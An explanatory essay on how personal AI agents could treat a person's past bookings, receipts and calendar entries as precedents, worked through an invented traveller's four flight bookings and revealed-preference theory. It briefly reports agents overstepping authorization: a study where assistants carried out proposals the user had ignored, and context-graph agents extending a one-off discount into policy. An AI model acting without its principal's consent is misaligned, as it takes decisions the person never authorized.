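# Past decision logs as precedents for a personal AI agent

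## Past decisions as precedents for a personal agent

A personal AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts for one person through that person's accounts. It can read their email and calendar, fill in forms on websites and, in some products, make payments. These tasks involve many small choices that the instructions don't settle. Someone who asks for a flight on Friday morning hasn't said how much a stopover would bother them, and may never have quantified it.

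A personal agent can use the person's past decisions as one source of guidance. It searches their email, purchases and calendar for earlier choices that resemble the current one and gives them some weight, much as courts consult earlier rulings, called precedents, in comparable disputes. The idea is older than language models, and researchers were already building calendar programs that learned from their users' past meetings in the 1990s. But companies now sell agents that can search an inbox and then spend money, so it matters how much the earlier choices reflect the person's judgment and how much they reflect constraints, fatigue, mistakes and circumstances.

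The *principal* is the person on whose behalf the agent decides. The *decision log* is the traces that the principal's choices leave in email, receipts, calendars and similar data. Most of these traces exist for some purpose other than recording preferences. An airline, for example, sends a confirmation so that the passenger can board. A *decision record* is a structured entry made from the log, with fields for the situation, the options, the choice, who made it, the reasons if known, and how it turned out. The *precedent library* is the searchable collection of these records. A *precedent* is a past decision used to guide a new, similar one, so an old hotel booking becomes a precedent only when an agent uses it this way.

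The last term is *label*, the outcome recorded for a past case, such as "bought" or "approved", as distinct from the facts of the case. The term comes from machine learning, where a program trains on examples marked with the right answer, such as photographs of cats labelled "cat". This origin can mislead, because a purchase correctly labelled "bought" may still have been a bad idea.

### Mara's four bookings

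The worked example from here on is Mara, an invented traveller. She is choosing between two flights for a four-day holiday, a nonstop at $420 and a one-stop at $290. Her log holds four earlier bookings in which she faced the same kind of choice.

| Booking | Nonstop fare | One-stop fare | Mara bought | Extra cost of the nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $460 | $310 | One-stop | $150 (48%) |
| B | $380 | $300 | Nonstop | $80 (27%) |
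| C | $300 | $240 | One-stop | $60 (25%) |
| D | $500 | $390 | Nonstop | $110 (28%) |
| New trip | $420 | $290 | Undecided | $130 (45%) |

Each of the first four rows is a decision record that includes the options and the choice but not the reasons or the results.

No limit on the extra price of a nonstop fits all of Mara's past bookings. Bookings B and D put her limit at $110 or above, and A puts it below $150, but in C she turned down a nonstop that cost only $60 extra. A percentage limit fails too, since she refused a 25 percent premium in C and paid 27 percent in B. Even if an agent treats C as an exception, the dollar amounts don't settle the new booking. Its $130 premium is $20 more than in D, where she paid, and $20 less than in A, where she didn't. In percentage terms the new trip is much closer to A, which favours the one-stop. The answer can therefore depend on whether the agent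 compares dollars or percentages, and Mara never said which it should use.

### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Artificial intelligence has an established name for solving new problems from old ones, case-based reasoning. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, describe its traditional cycle as four steps:

- *Retrieve*: the system searches its stored cases for ones similar to the new problem.
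- *Reuse*: it takes the solution from those cases as a starting proposal.
- *Revise*: it adapts the proposal where the new problem differs from the old ones.
- *Retain*: it stores the new case, with its solution, for later use.

In Mara's case, the first step might bring back A and D, the two bookings closest in dollar premium. Reuse then produces two contradictory proposals. During revision, the agent would have to ask what is different this time, for instance whether time spent on a layover matters more on a four-day trip. If the agent then buys the one-stop because of A, retention adds a fifth booking to the library that seems to confirm A, although Mara has shown nothing new about her tastes. This is one reason to record who made each decision.

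Retrieval today often relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Mara's request for a holiday flight would be close to her old airline confirmations and far from a plumber's invoice, even if the request and the confirmations shared almost no words. This narrows the search a great deal, but it may not help much in ranking A against D, since both are about choosing between a nonstop and a one-stop flight.

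The cycle is useful in technical settings. Ma and colleagues built a version for language-model agents that retrieves lessons from earlier tasks, adds them to the description of the new task, and afterwards updates its memory based on what went right or wrong. They tested it on six kinds of complex task, including diagnosing faulty AI training runs, with fifteen test samples for each. It matched or beat the best of four simpler methods on every kind, with the clearest gains on the harder ones.

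I would expect less of that success to carry over to a personal library than the shared method suggests.

The failures in those experiments are timeouts, blank outputs and data in the wrong format, which are easy to detect. The system can turn each into a rule for next time. A bad flight booking produces no comparable signal. If booking C was a mistake, the confirmation email looks the same as one for a booking Mara was happy with.

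### What agents on sale can reach and do

Google took a large step towards this kind of search on 14 January 2026, when it let users connect its Gemini assistant to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. The connection is off by default, and Google offered it first to paying subscribers in the United States. Woodward (2026) says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini planned a family's spring break using their interests and past trips in Gmail and Photos, and proposed an overnight train journey. Past choices guided a new one in this example, though Woodward concedes that the assistant can misinterpret such records.

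At that stage Gemini mostly gave advice, but by November it could act. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, reported that its Tasks mode, which began in May as Gemini Spark, had become free in six countries and could now phone businesses, book appointments and make purchases. In one of Google's examples, it called two car dealerships and found a service slot that fitted the owner's calendar. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) lists emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards among the material it can draw on. Users can set a hard spending cap, and Gemini should stop for confirmation before it clicks "Buy".

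These purchases also add to the log. According to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026), the Google Wallet app gathers receipts, boarding passes and tickets from Gmail and other Google apps, and Google designed Gemini's own receipts to go there too. A later search could therefore return both Mara's own purchases and those Gemini made for her.

Companies other than Google have also introduced personal agents. Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives sending an email and booking travel as examples of its simpler tasks. Anthropic followed in October with Duet, which its *Claude Duet* presents as an agent for the inbox, calendar and follow-ups, still in research preview with a waitlist. OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, at the end of September. Newsroom America's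 *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises an early test by the journalist Casey Newton, in which a dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule. Although the clash itself was a matter of fact, deciding which engagement should give way involved a small choice.

The newest development is mainly a lower price. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan worldwide; a personal account had previously needed a plan starting at $100. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that a dot can work from a connected inbox, use saved logins with permission and, in the United States, check out at online shops. The user still controls payment by approving every purchase, but the agent has already chosen which options to show them.

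An agent can use a record of a past purchase without treating it as a precedent. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot uses the purchase only as a fact about what the user owns and how much they paid. The purchase would become a precedent if the dot used it to choose the user's next television.

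A library of decisions also differs from the profile that some assistants keep. OpenAI describes a summary page where users can review and correct what ChatGPT has gathered about their work, hobbies and travel interests. For Mara, such a page might read "prefers nonstop flights when the price is reasonable". That summary is short and easy to correct, but it would hide booking C, which doesn't fit the pattern. A precedent library would keep all four bookings, including C.

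Businesses can also limit an agent's reach. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents on its platform. An agent might find a United confirmation in Mara's inbox but be unable to buy her next ticket from the airline.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

An agent that consults past decisions could be trying to predict what the person would do, get them what they want, or decide as they would on reflection. These aims often lead to the same choice. Reordering the person's usual toothpaste, for example, probably satisfies all three.

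Suppose a man joins the same gym every January for $600 a year and stops going by March. His employer offers the same membership for $450, but he has never noticed the offer. An agent built to predict him would sign him up at $600, because that is what he would do. An agent built to get him what he wants would infer that he wants a membership and find him the $450 one. An agent trying to decide as he would on reflection would also consider the missed visits, and might suggest a ten-visit pass.

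Prediction is the easiest of these to test. A researcher can hide one of the man's past choices, ask the agent to guess it, and record how often the agent is right. But this test rewards the agent for reproducing his oversights along with his tastes. It is harder to establish whether he got what he wanted, though a researcher can ask him, and returns and complaints give some indication. Deciding as he would on reflection means following his *considered preference*, which is what he would want with adequate information and without passing pressures, and his inbox doesn't list those preferences. Some choices may not even have a settled answer, since a person who thought hard about a $130 difference on two separate days might reach different conclusions.

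A past decision conveys judgment, in the sense of the third aim, to the extent that it helps the agent reach the decision its principal would reach on reflection. This aim applies only to choices the principal has left open, and doesn't permit the agent to overrule instructions paternalistically. If a man asks for a gym membership, the agent should get him one.

Product descriptions tend not to distinguish the aims. OpenAI promises that dots "get things done your way", and says in its Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), that a dot learns the user's preferences and way of thinking as they work together. An agent that paid $600 for the gym would, in a sense, be doing things the man's way.

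A pure predictor would base its choice for Mara on her two nonstop and two one-stop bookings. An agent trying to get her what she wants could look for a cheaper nonstop that she hasn't seen. To decide as she would on reflection, an agent would need to know how much a few hours of a four-day holiday are worth to her. It would also need to know why she refused to pay $60 extra in booking C but paid $110 in booking D, and the log records the fares but not her reasons.

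## Turning email, purchases and calendars into decision records

Each row in the table of Mara's bookings would have started as a message along the lines of "Your flight is confirmed, total $310". An agent has to do six things before a message like this becomes a decision record:

1. Detect that someone made a decision.
2. Identify who made it and for whom.
3. Reconstruct the *choice set*, the options that were open to the person at the time.
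4. Record the constraints in force, such as a budget or an employer's rule.
5. Find any reason the person gave.
6. Link later events, such as a return, a cancellation or a complaint.

Software has handled the first step for years, at least for purchases and bookings. *Anatomy of a Privacy-Safe Large-Scale Information Extraction System Over Email* (2018) describes Juicer, a Google system that extracts structured data from email and was already serving over a billion Gmail users a day. Such data can be used to remind people that a bill is due or tell them when their flight leaves, which requires only the facts in the message.

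*DNative-Twin* (2026), which deals with decisions by AI agents, lists what a system must keep so that someone can reconstruct a decision later. The list includes the knowledge available at the time, the policies and constraints that applied, the people involved and their roles, who had authority, and the outcome. An inbox happens to contain some of what a precedent needs, but how much depends on whether the item is a receipt, a calendar entry or a conversation.

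### Receipts

Google publishes a template that shops can use to make their order emails machine-readable. It requires the merchant, order number, price and accepted offer, and has optional fields for the date, the payment method, any discount and whether the item is a gift. It has no field for the offers the customer turned down, the reason for the purchase or the most they were willing to spend.

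The agent therefore has to find the rejected options somewhere else, perhaps in browsing history, price-alert emails or an abandoned basket. It could also check the shop's current listings, but prices and stock will have changed. Suppose Mara had set up price alerts for each route, and the agent got the fares she turned down from those alerts. It would then know what the airlines were selling when each alert went out, but not which flights were on her screen when she paid.

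People can't turn down an option they haven't noticed. The man who pays $600 for his gym never saw his employer's $450 offer. If the agent adds that offer to his choice set, it will look as if he saw both prices and chose the higher one. A good record separates the options that existed from those the person saw.

In *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded the options shoppers saw by asking volunteers to install a browser plugin and shop on Amazon as usual for four weeks. For each action, the plugin saved the page, a screenshot and a note of which clickable items were in view. The dataset covers 51 shoppers, 692 shopping sessions and 28,904 actions. For privacy, the plugin skipped the checkout pages, so the researchers had to infer purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now". An inbox has the opposite gap, because it holds the purchase but not the alternatives.

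Receipts are also better for identifying who paid than who chose the item or will use it. The sample booking in Google's *Event Reservation* template is for a Foo Fighters concert, under the name John Smith. Senders can add the number of seats, but if there are two, the booking doesn't show who the second seat is for or which of the two people likes the band.

### Calendars

An accepted invitation shows that a meeting went into someone's calendar, but seldom why, or whether the person had much say. Someone who accepts an 8 a.m. call may like early calls, or may have a manager in another time zone. In *Why legal agentic memory systems need a fiduciary standard*, Misra and Kapoor give the example of a memory system that infers a preference for morning meetings from a few early bookings. They work for Thomson Reuters, which sells a legal AI product, and they argue that ordinary users can tolerate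 this sort of mistake because they can just move the meeting. That seems right for one meeting, but it's less reassuring when the agent schedules all of them.

Some calendar entries duplicate decisions already recorded in email. Google Calendar automatically adds flights, concerts and restaurant bookings from confirmation emails, according to Google's *Unlock the power of your emails with schema.org*. One flight can then appear as both a receipt and an event, and an agent that counts each record as a decision would count it twice. Matching reservation numbers should catch most of these duplicates.

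It is harder to tell whether the principal authorized an entry. A partner, a colleague or an AI agent may have added it, and software can lose track of whether the principal ever agreed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios to test this. In a typical one, an assistant proposes to decline all future cold sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the conversation and ignores the proposal in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed, and ask if they didn't.

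Even with the whole conversation history, the four models got both versions right in only 3 to 14 percent of pairs. The best combination of model and memory software reached 23 percent. One such combination did worse when the researchers supplied the text of the assistant's proposals without the user's response, carrying out 53 percent of ignored proposals, up from 26 percent.

These were small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better. But adding an explicit note of whether the user had accepted helped two of the four, raising one from 9 to 34 percent and the other from 7 to 41. That is a decent argument for recording who proposed something separately from who agreed to it, since a record like "Mara declines sales pitches" includes neither fact.

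### Email conversations

Email is the most likely place to find the reason for a decision, but people write their reasons for an audience. Someone who doesn't want to go to a dinner may say they have an early start. An employee explaining an expensive flight to the accounts department will mention the meeting it got them to and probably leave out that they wanted more legroom. *Agentic Context Management* (2026), a paper from the memory vendor Maximem, makes the similar point that the reasons companies have on file are often justifications people came up with afterwards.

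The agent should keep these reasons, since many are true, but record who each message was for and whether it came before or after the choice. "I can't face another layover", sent to a friend before booking, is better evidence than the same words in a request for a refund.

Email also contains much of what happened after a decision. An order number can link a receipt to a return, but a complaint may arrive weeks later in a different conversation, with no number in it. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) offers a method for the easier case of a conversation between a user and an agent. The software classifies each later message as a correction, an acceptance or a new request by looking for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", with a language model as a fallback. The most developed version also groups corrections by the person who made them, so that one person's wishes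 don't end up in another's record.

They tested several ways of storing such sessions on 71 scenarios, scoring how well an agent applied an earlier correction to a new case. Cutting the raw log into searchable pieces scored 55 percent, partly because this separated corrections from what they corrected. Adding annotations, including the classification of later messages, raised the score to 63 percent, and storing decisions as linked records raised it to 70 percent. The gains suggest that building records is worthwhile, though in these sessions the user had said outright what was wrong. In an inbox, "We actually loved the hotel" contains one of the warning words but is not a complaint, and a disappointing purchase may produce no message at all. If an agent finds no complaint, it should record the person's satisfaction as unknown.

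### Decisions that leave little trace

Even perfect records of everything in the log would be a skewed sample of a person's decisions, because deciding not to buy something usually leaves no record equivalent to a receipt. An unanswered invitation could be a polite refusal or an email the person never opened. People also never consider most of the things they could have done.

The OPeRA data gives some idea of how much a purchase history leaves out. After filtering, it contains 527 shopping sessions and 208 actions labeled "terminate". *Shop-R1* (2025), which also used this dataset, defines that action as leaving the website without finding a product the shopper wanted. If no session has more than one such action, about two in five sessions ended this way and would not have produced an emailed receipt.

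Email, purchases and calendars also miss decisions made in conversation. Forrester's *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* notes that businesses make many important decisions in phone calls and hallways, and may keep no notes of them. Families do too, probably more than businesses.

Suppose Mara also looked into six trips she never took. On each one the nonstop cost $200 more than the one-stop, and she decided she would rather stay home than pay the extra or change planes. Her log still shows four bookings, two of them nonstop. An agent could learn something from these about which flight she picks once she has decided to go, but nothing about when she would rather not go, so it might book her a seventh trip on the same terms.

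### The errors Google listed

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists mistakes that Google published when it connected Gemini to people's apps in January 2026. Most of the examples are records with a wrong or missing field. The list does not include how often each mistake occurs.

Several errors attribute one person's tastes to another. Gemini might find a receipt for heavy metal tickets and suggest more concerts, when the user bought them as a birthday present for their brother. A shared household YouTube account can cause the same confusion, since one person's viewing becomes evidence about another's taste. Woodward adds that if a parent appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course, Gemini may conclude that they enjoy golf, when they go out of love for their son.

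Others involve something that happened later. Gemini may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day, because it tends to treat a confirmation email as proof of a completed action. It may also suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since divorced. In a milder case from *iPrefBench* (2026), a user asked an agent to start their usual morning workout. The agent found many morning runs in the activity history and began recording a run, but the user had switched to cycling over the past month.

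Better language models won't fix all of these, because in some cases the fact isn't in the data. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions in conversation that the jasmine tea they bought is a birthday present for their sister. All ten memories that the software stored from conversations like this recorded that the purchase was a gift. But a receipt for concert tickets usually doesn't show whether the tickets are a gift.

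Users can correct Gemini, for example by telling it that they don't like golf. But Venkatachary's list also includes missed corrections, such as a steakhouse recommendation a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak.

### What lay behind Mara's bookings

Mara's four bookings also have a history, little of which is in the confirmations. Booking A was a work trip, and her employer capped flights at $350. Here is the full record, with entries the agent could not get from her log marked as missing.

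| Field | Booking A | Source in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Work trip to a client meeting | Calendar entry in the destination city |
| Time of choice | Tuesday, 10:40 a.m. | Confirmation email |
| Chooser | Mara | Missing: a colleague could have booked it |
| Chosen for | Mara, travelling for her employer | Passenger name and calendar |
| Options that existed | Nonstop at $460, one-stop at $310 | Price alert |
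| Options she saw | Both flights | Missing |
| Constraints | Employer's cap of $350 | Missing |
| Choice | One-stop at $310 | Confirmation email |
| Stated reason | The nonstop was over the cap | Missing |
| Later events | No cancellation or complaint | A search that found neither |
| Satisfaction | Unknown | Missing |
| Endorsement | None | Missing |

*Endorsement*, in the last row, means a statement by the principal that a past decision should guide later ones. Almost no entry in an ordinary log has one.

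The most important missing entry is the cap. It ruled out the $460 nonstop, so booking A doesn't show whether Mara would have paid the extra $150 herself. The employer's travel policy probably exists in writing, but in her work account. Woodward notes that Google's connection to Gmail was available only for personal accounts at launch. An agent with that access could not have found the policy.

In booking B, the one-stop flight landed after midnight, and the trip was only four days long. The $80 Mara paid for the nonstop also got her a reasonable arrival time. Her price alert listed the fares but not the arrival times. An agent might find the one-stop's arrival time if it checked old flight schedules.

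The log contains far more about booking C. The confirmation shows that Mara booked it at 1 a.m., and her sent mail includes her complaint to the airline after she missed her connection. An agent that follows the steps above could combine these into a very different record from "Mara chose to save $60". It should read the complaint with some care, though. Mara was hoping for compensation, so she wrote at length about the late first flight and didn't mention that she had picked the shortest connection on offer.

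Booking D was for Mara's mother, who is named as the passenger on the ticket. An agent that files purchases under the person who paid would still record it as one of Mara's own flights. The ticket also doesn't show whether Mara chose the nonstop or her mother asked for it.

### Recording reasons when the decision is made

Companies also struggle to reconstruct the reasons for their past decisions, so some software firms want to record those reasons when the decisions are made. They call the result a *context graph*, a searchable network that links decisions to the people, policies and events behind them.

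The best-known case for the idea is *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, a December 2025 essay by Garg and Jaya Gupta. Both work at Foundation Capital, a venture capital firm, and the essay is an investor's view of a market. It promotes several startups by name, including the accounting company Maximor, and Foundation Capital lists an announcement of its investment in Maximor.

The essay distinguishes rules, which tell an agent what to do in general, from decision traces, which show what people did in a specific case and why. In its main example, an agent proposes a 20 percent discount to keep a customer, although company policy caps discounts at 10 percent unless service problems justify an exception. The agent finds three serious outages, an open complaint from a customer threatening to cancel, and a similar exception that a vice-president approved the previous quarter. The finance department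 agrees to the discount. Afterwards the sales database contains only "20% discount" and, like Mara's receipt, leaves out the reasons. Garg argues that software has to capture the context while the decision is happening, because most of it is gone by the time the data reaches an archive.

Stegeman's *What are decision traces in a context graph* describes a product from the database company Neo4j that stores an agent's decision, its reasoning steps, the tools it used, the surrounding context and the outcome. Another agent can then search for similar decisions and treat them as precedents. In the sample code, the program records the outcome of a refund request as "Refund approved" and marks it as a success as soon as the agent finishes, before anyone could know whether the refund was a good idea.

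FlexRule, which sells competing software for writing out decision rules, objected in January 2026 that an agent using a context graph can turn an exception into policy without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a vice-president might approve a one-off 30 percent discount because a client has had a bad experience. The context graph stores the approval, and a month later an agent finds it and offers the same discount to a similar client.

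FlexRule also has a product to sell, but its objection is fair. Garg openly hopes to turn "exceptions into precedent", and in the essay's example last quarter's exception helps justify the new one. The finance department still has to approve the new discount, which is a real safeguard, but Garg expects companies to automate more of the process as similar cases repeat. Storing the reason for the earlier discount would help, because the agent could check whether the new client had a bad experience too. An endorsement field would help more, since the vice-president could mark the earlier discount as a one-off at the time. Forrester, an analyst firm, adds that storing traces is easier than keeping them accurate. It wants each trace to show who decided, under what authority, and whether a later decision has replaced it.

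A personal agent could use part of this approach. When it handles a purchase, it can save the options on the screen, the budget the user gave it and the time, without asking the user anything. Recording reasons takes more effort, because someone has to type them. The OPeRA plugin had an 8 percent chance of asking shoppers to explain themselves at certain actions, and it collected 604 explanations for 28,904 actions, or about 2 percent. Those shoppers had volunteered for a study, and few people would tolerate many such questions about routine purchases.

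The agent could ask about a choice only when the reason matters and the log is unlikely to contain it. If it had asked Mara during booking A why she didn't want the nonstop, she could have mentioned the cap in a few words. During booking C, at 1 a.m., she might have typed only "cheaper".

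## What a recorded choice shows about preference

Even if an agent filled in every missing entry in Mara's records, it would still have to infer what she wanted from what she bought. Economists have argued about this step since 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to base the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone. At the time, economists explained purchases by saying that people maximise *utility*, roughly the satisfaction they get, which nobody knew how to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Samuelson wanted to drop utility and work only from observable behaviour. A person's *revealed preference* is the ranking of options that would explain their observed choices.

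### The weak axiom

Some sets of choices don't fit any ranking. Under Samuelson's main condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y from a set that contains x. Someone who orders soup when salad is also on the menu breaks the axiom if they later order salad when soup is available.

A person can obey this rule and still choose soup over salad, salad over pie, and pie over soup. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger condition that rules out such cycles, and showed that consumers who meet it behave as if they were maximising some utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases.

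This approach is attractive to someone building a precedent library because software can test whether a log fits any ranking. If it does, the software can compute such a ranking and apply it to options the person has never faced, without asking them anything.

If the agent treats each flight at each fare as a separate option, Mara's bookings can't violate the weak axiom, because no two of them offered the same flights at the same fares. For the same reason, the agent can't infer anything from them about the new trip. If it instead treats all nonstops as one option and all one-stops as another, bookings A and B contradict each other. It is more useful to assume that avoiding a stop is worth a fixed amount to Mara, *v* dollars, and that she buys the nonstop whenever it costs less than *v* extra. As before, no single value fits all four bookings, because *v* must be at most $60 to fit C, at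 least $80 to fit B, and at least $110 to fit D.

An exact test of consistency would reject the log at this point. Varian, in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, proposed measures of how close people come to consistency, and found that 38 consumers came very close. A simplified version counts the money Mara must have wasted. If *v* is $100, she wasted $40 in C, where she gave up a $100 benefit to save $60, and $10 in D, where she paid $110 for the same benefit. Any *v* from $80 to $110 gives a total of $50, and no other value gives less. Her four tickets cost $1,430, so she wasted about 3.5 percent of what she spent.

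Mara is nearly consistent by this measure. Under the theory, the agent should buy the one-stop, because the new nonstop costs $130 extra, more than any of the best-fitting values of *v*.

### Five premises

That recommendation treats every booking as evidence of Mara's taste. For booking B, the inference goes like this:

1. Mara chose the nonstop.
2. The one-stop was available, and she knew it.
3. Her choice followed her own ranking of the two.
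4. She still ranks them that way.
5. The ranking applies to the new trip.

The agent has to make the same five assumptions about the other bookings, with the flights swapped for A and C. Each assumption fails, or might fail, for at least one of the four bookings.

Mara may not have chosen booking D, her mother's ticket, herself. If her mother asked for the nonstop, the log records her mother's choice and Mara's payment. If Mara picked it, the booking shows what she would spend on her mother's comfort, which may be more than she would spend on her own.

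In booking A the rejected flight wasn't available, because it cost more than her employer's cap. An option can also be available without the person knowing about it. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay point out that the standard argument assumes people consider everything they could choose. Someone who picks the best item on the first page of search results may prefer something on the second page. In their model, if removing an option the person didn't choose changes what they choose, they must have noticed that option. But this inference requires seeing the person choose from nearly the same list twice, and an inbox rarely contains two such choices.

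Booking C gives the clearest reason to doubt that Mara's choice followed her ranking. At 1 a.m., a tired person might sort the flights by price and take the first one. The agent can't rule out that fatigue affected this booking. The next section covers the empirical question of how much fatigue changes decisions in general.

Mara's preferences may also have changed since that booking. She missed her connection, which may have put her off layovers, or only off short ones. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that preferences and behaviour influence each other, so people often come to like something after doing it. If an agent assumed Mara liked one-stop flights and kept booking them, she might eventually come to prefer them.

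Booking B passes the other tests fairly well, but it may not apply to the new trip. The one-stop in B landed after midnight, and Mara paid $80 partly to avoid that. If the new one-stop lands at four in the afternoon, that reason no longer applies.

The log supports very little of the calculation. The $110 at the top of the range, which made the new nonstop look too expensive, came from Mara's mother's ticket. The log does show that Mara once paid $80 for a nonstop that also got her there at a reasonable hour. She might also pay $130 for one, and the log doesn't show otherwise.

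The other bookings are still useful. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, by the economists Rubinstein and Salant, recommends models in which a choice can be evidence of something other than a preference for the chosen option. Booking A, read together with the travel policy, is a good guide to Mara's next work trip, but it isn't evidence about her holidays.

### The last apple

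Polite choices can also violate the weak axiom, even when the reasoning behind them is sound. In one example from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993), a dinner guest takes nothing when a single apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken that apple if there had been two. This violates the axiom because she could have taken the apple or nothing in both cases, and her choice between them changed. Sen argues that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

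People can also learn from the menu itself. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. An airline's checkout page might have a milder effect of this kind if it offers insurance against missed connections and Mara starts to wonder whether she will miss hers.

Removing an option can also change what someone chooses, even if they never chose that option. Ghersengorin (2025), in *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit*, models people who want an option's substitutes more once the option is unavailable. For example, an employee who has always flown standard economy might start paying for extra legroom after the company bans business class.

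The usual reply is that the options need better descriptions. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so the guest hasn't reversed a preference. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) give a formal version of this reply in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. They list every case in which a norm forbids a particular option in a particular set, then ask only whether the person chose the best of the permitted options. Mara's travel policy fits this version as a norm that forbids the nonstop in booking A.

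This approach risks explaining away any choice. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restrictions on which norms may go on the list, though they don't claim that every possible list is sensible. An agent could therefore take any log and mark each option the person turned down as forbidden. Every choice would then be the best available because it was the only option left, and the log would be consistent but useless for predicting anything.

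*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, by the economists Kőszegi and Rabin, gives an example of how reinterpreting a choice can hide the preference behind it. After six heads in a row, a person betting on the next toss chooses to win blueberries if it comes up tails and huckleberries if it comes up heads. After six tails in a row, they choose the opposite. If they believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely (the gambler's fallacy), they are putting blueberries on the result they expect, so they probably like blueberries more. An observer who wants to avoid accusing them of a mistake could say instead that they enjoy betting on changes. That also fits the bets, but it no longer shows which berry they like more.

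A reasonable rule for an agent is to accept a new description only when evidence other than the puzzling choice supports it. The travel policy is written down, and old schedules would confirm the midnight arrival. If the agent explains booking C by deciding that Mara likes layovers on trips she books at 1 a.m., its only evidence is the booking it is trying to explain.

### Beliefs about the options

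Some economists equate preferring something with choosing it. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that this misdescribes their own work, because preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, had already called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended abandoning it. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's behavior badly.

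Booking C could be a milder case of the same thing. Suppose a layover bothers Mara about as much as losing $30, and a missed connection about as much as losing $200. If she thought she had a 5 percent chance of missing the short connection, the one-stop involved $40 worth of trouble and saved her $60, so she was right to take it. If the real chance was 30 percent, the trouble came to $90, and she would have bought the nonstop had she known. Her tastes are the same in both cases. An agent would need to know what she thought the risk was, and her record has no field for that.

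Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of this but still defends the method. Thoma argues that economists do need to know what people believe, but only to describe the options correctly. Sam, for example, chose a spoonful of what seemed to be avocado. Given that description, an economist can still treat preference as a pattern in choices, without a theory of what goes on in Sam's head. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, adds that such patterns can explain behaviour by unifying many separate choices, even if they don't identify a cause.

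Beck doubts that the concession can stay so small. Thoma would include a feature in the description whenever the person's belief about it would change the choice. Beck replies that to find those features, the economist has to learn what motivates the person, which the method was supposed to avoid. Beck adapts Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to keep calm. An observer who has seen only ordinary days will conclude that this person always prefers coffee. That conclusion fits every observation so far, but it wrongly predicts that the person will choose coffee before the next important meeting.

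A personal agent could use Thoma's version for toothpaste, since the buyer knows what is in the tube and the circumstances hardly change. It is much less safe for flights, where Mara has to guess about delays and each trip has a different purpose.

### Separating what people want from how well they pursue it

A person's actions can fail to reflect their wants for reasons such as false beliefs, forgetfulness, impatience and poor planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent all of these with one mathematical object, the *planner*, and ask whether an observer could work out the planner and the wants together.

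In their notation, *R* is a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns *R* into behaviour, written *p*(*R*). A perfectly rational planner always picks the action that best serves *R*, while a human planner sometimes fails to. The observer sees only *p*(*R*) and has to infer both *p* and *R* from it. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume the best case for the observer, in which it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

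It still can't find a unique answer. Each row of this table fits all four of Mara's bookings.

| Planner | Reward | Result in A, B, C, D | What would serve Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | *R*: 1 for the flight she bought, 0 for the other | One-stop, nonstop, one-stop, nonstop | The flights she bought |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −*R*: −1 for the flight she bought, 0 for the other | One-stop, nonstop, one-stop, nonstop | The flights she turned down |
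| Indifferent: produces these four purchases whatever the reward is | 0 for every flight | One-stop, nonstop, one-stop, nonstop | Either flight |

The anti-rational pair fits the recorded choices because its two reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that responds to any reward as *p* would respond to its negative, so applying −*p* to −*R* gives the same behaviour as applying *p* to *R*. In Mara's case, this pair implies that she hates every flight she has bought and is extremely good at getting what she hates.

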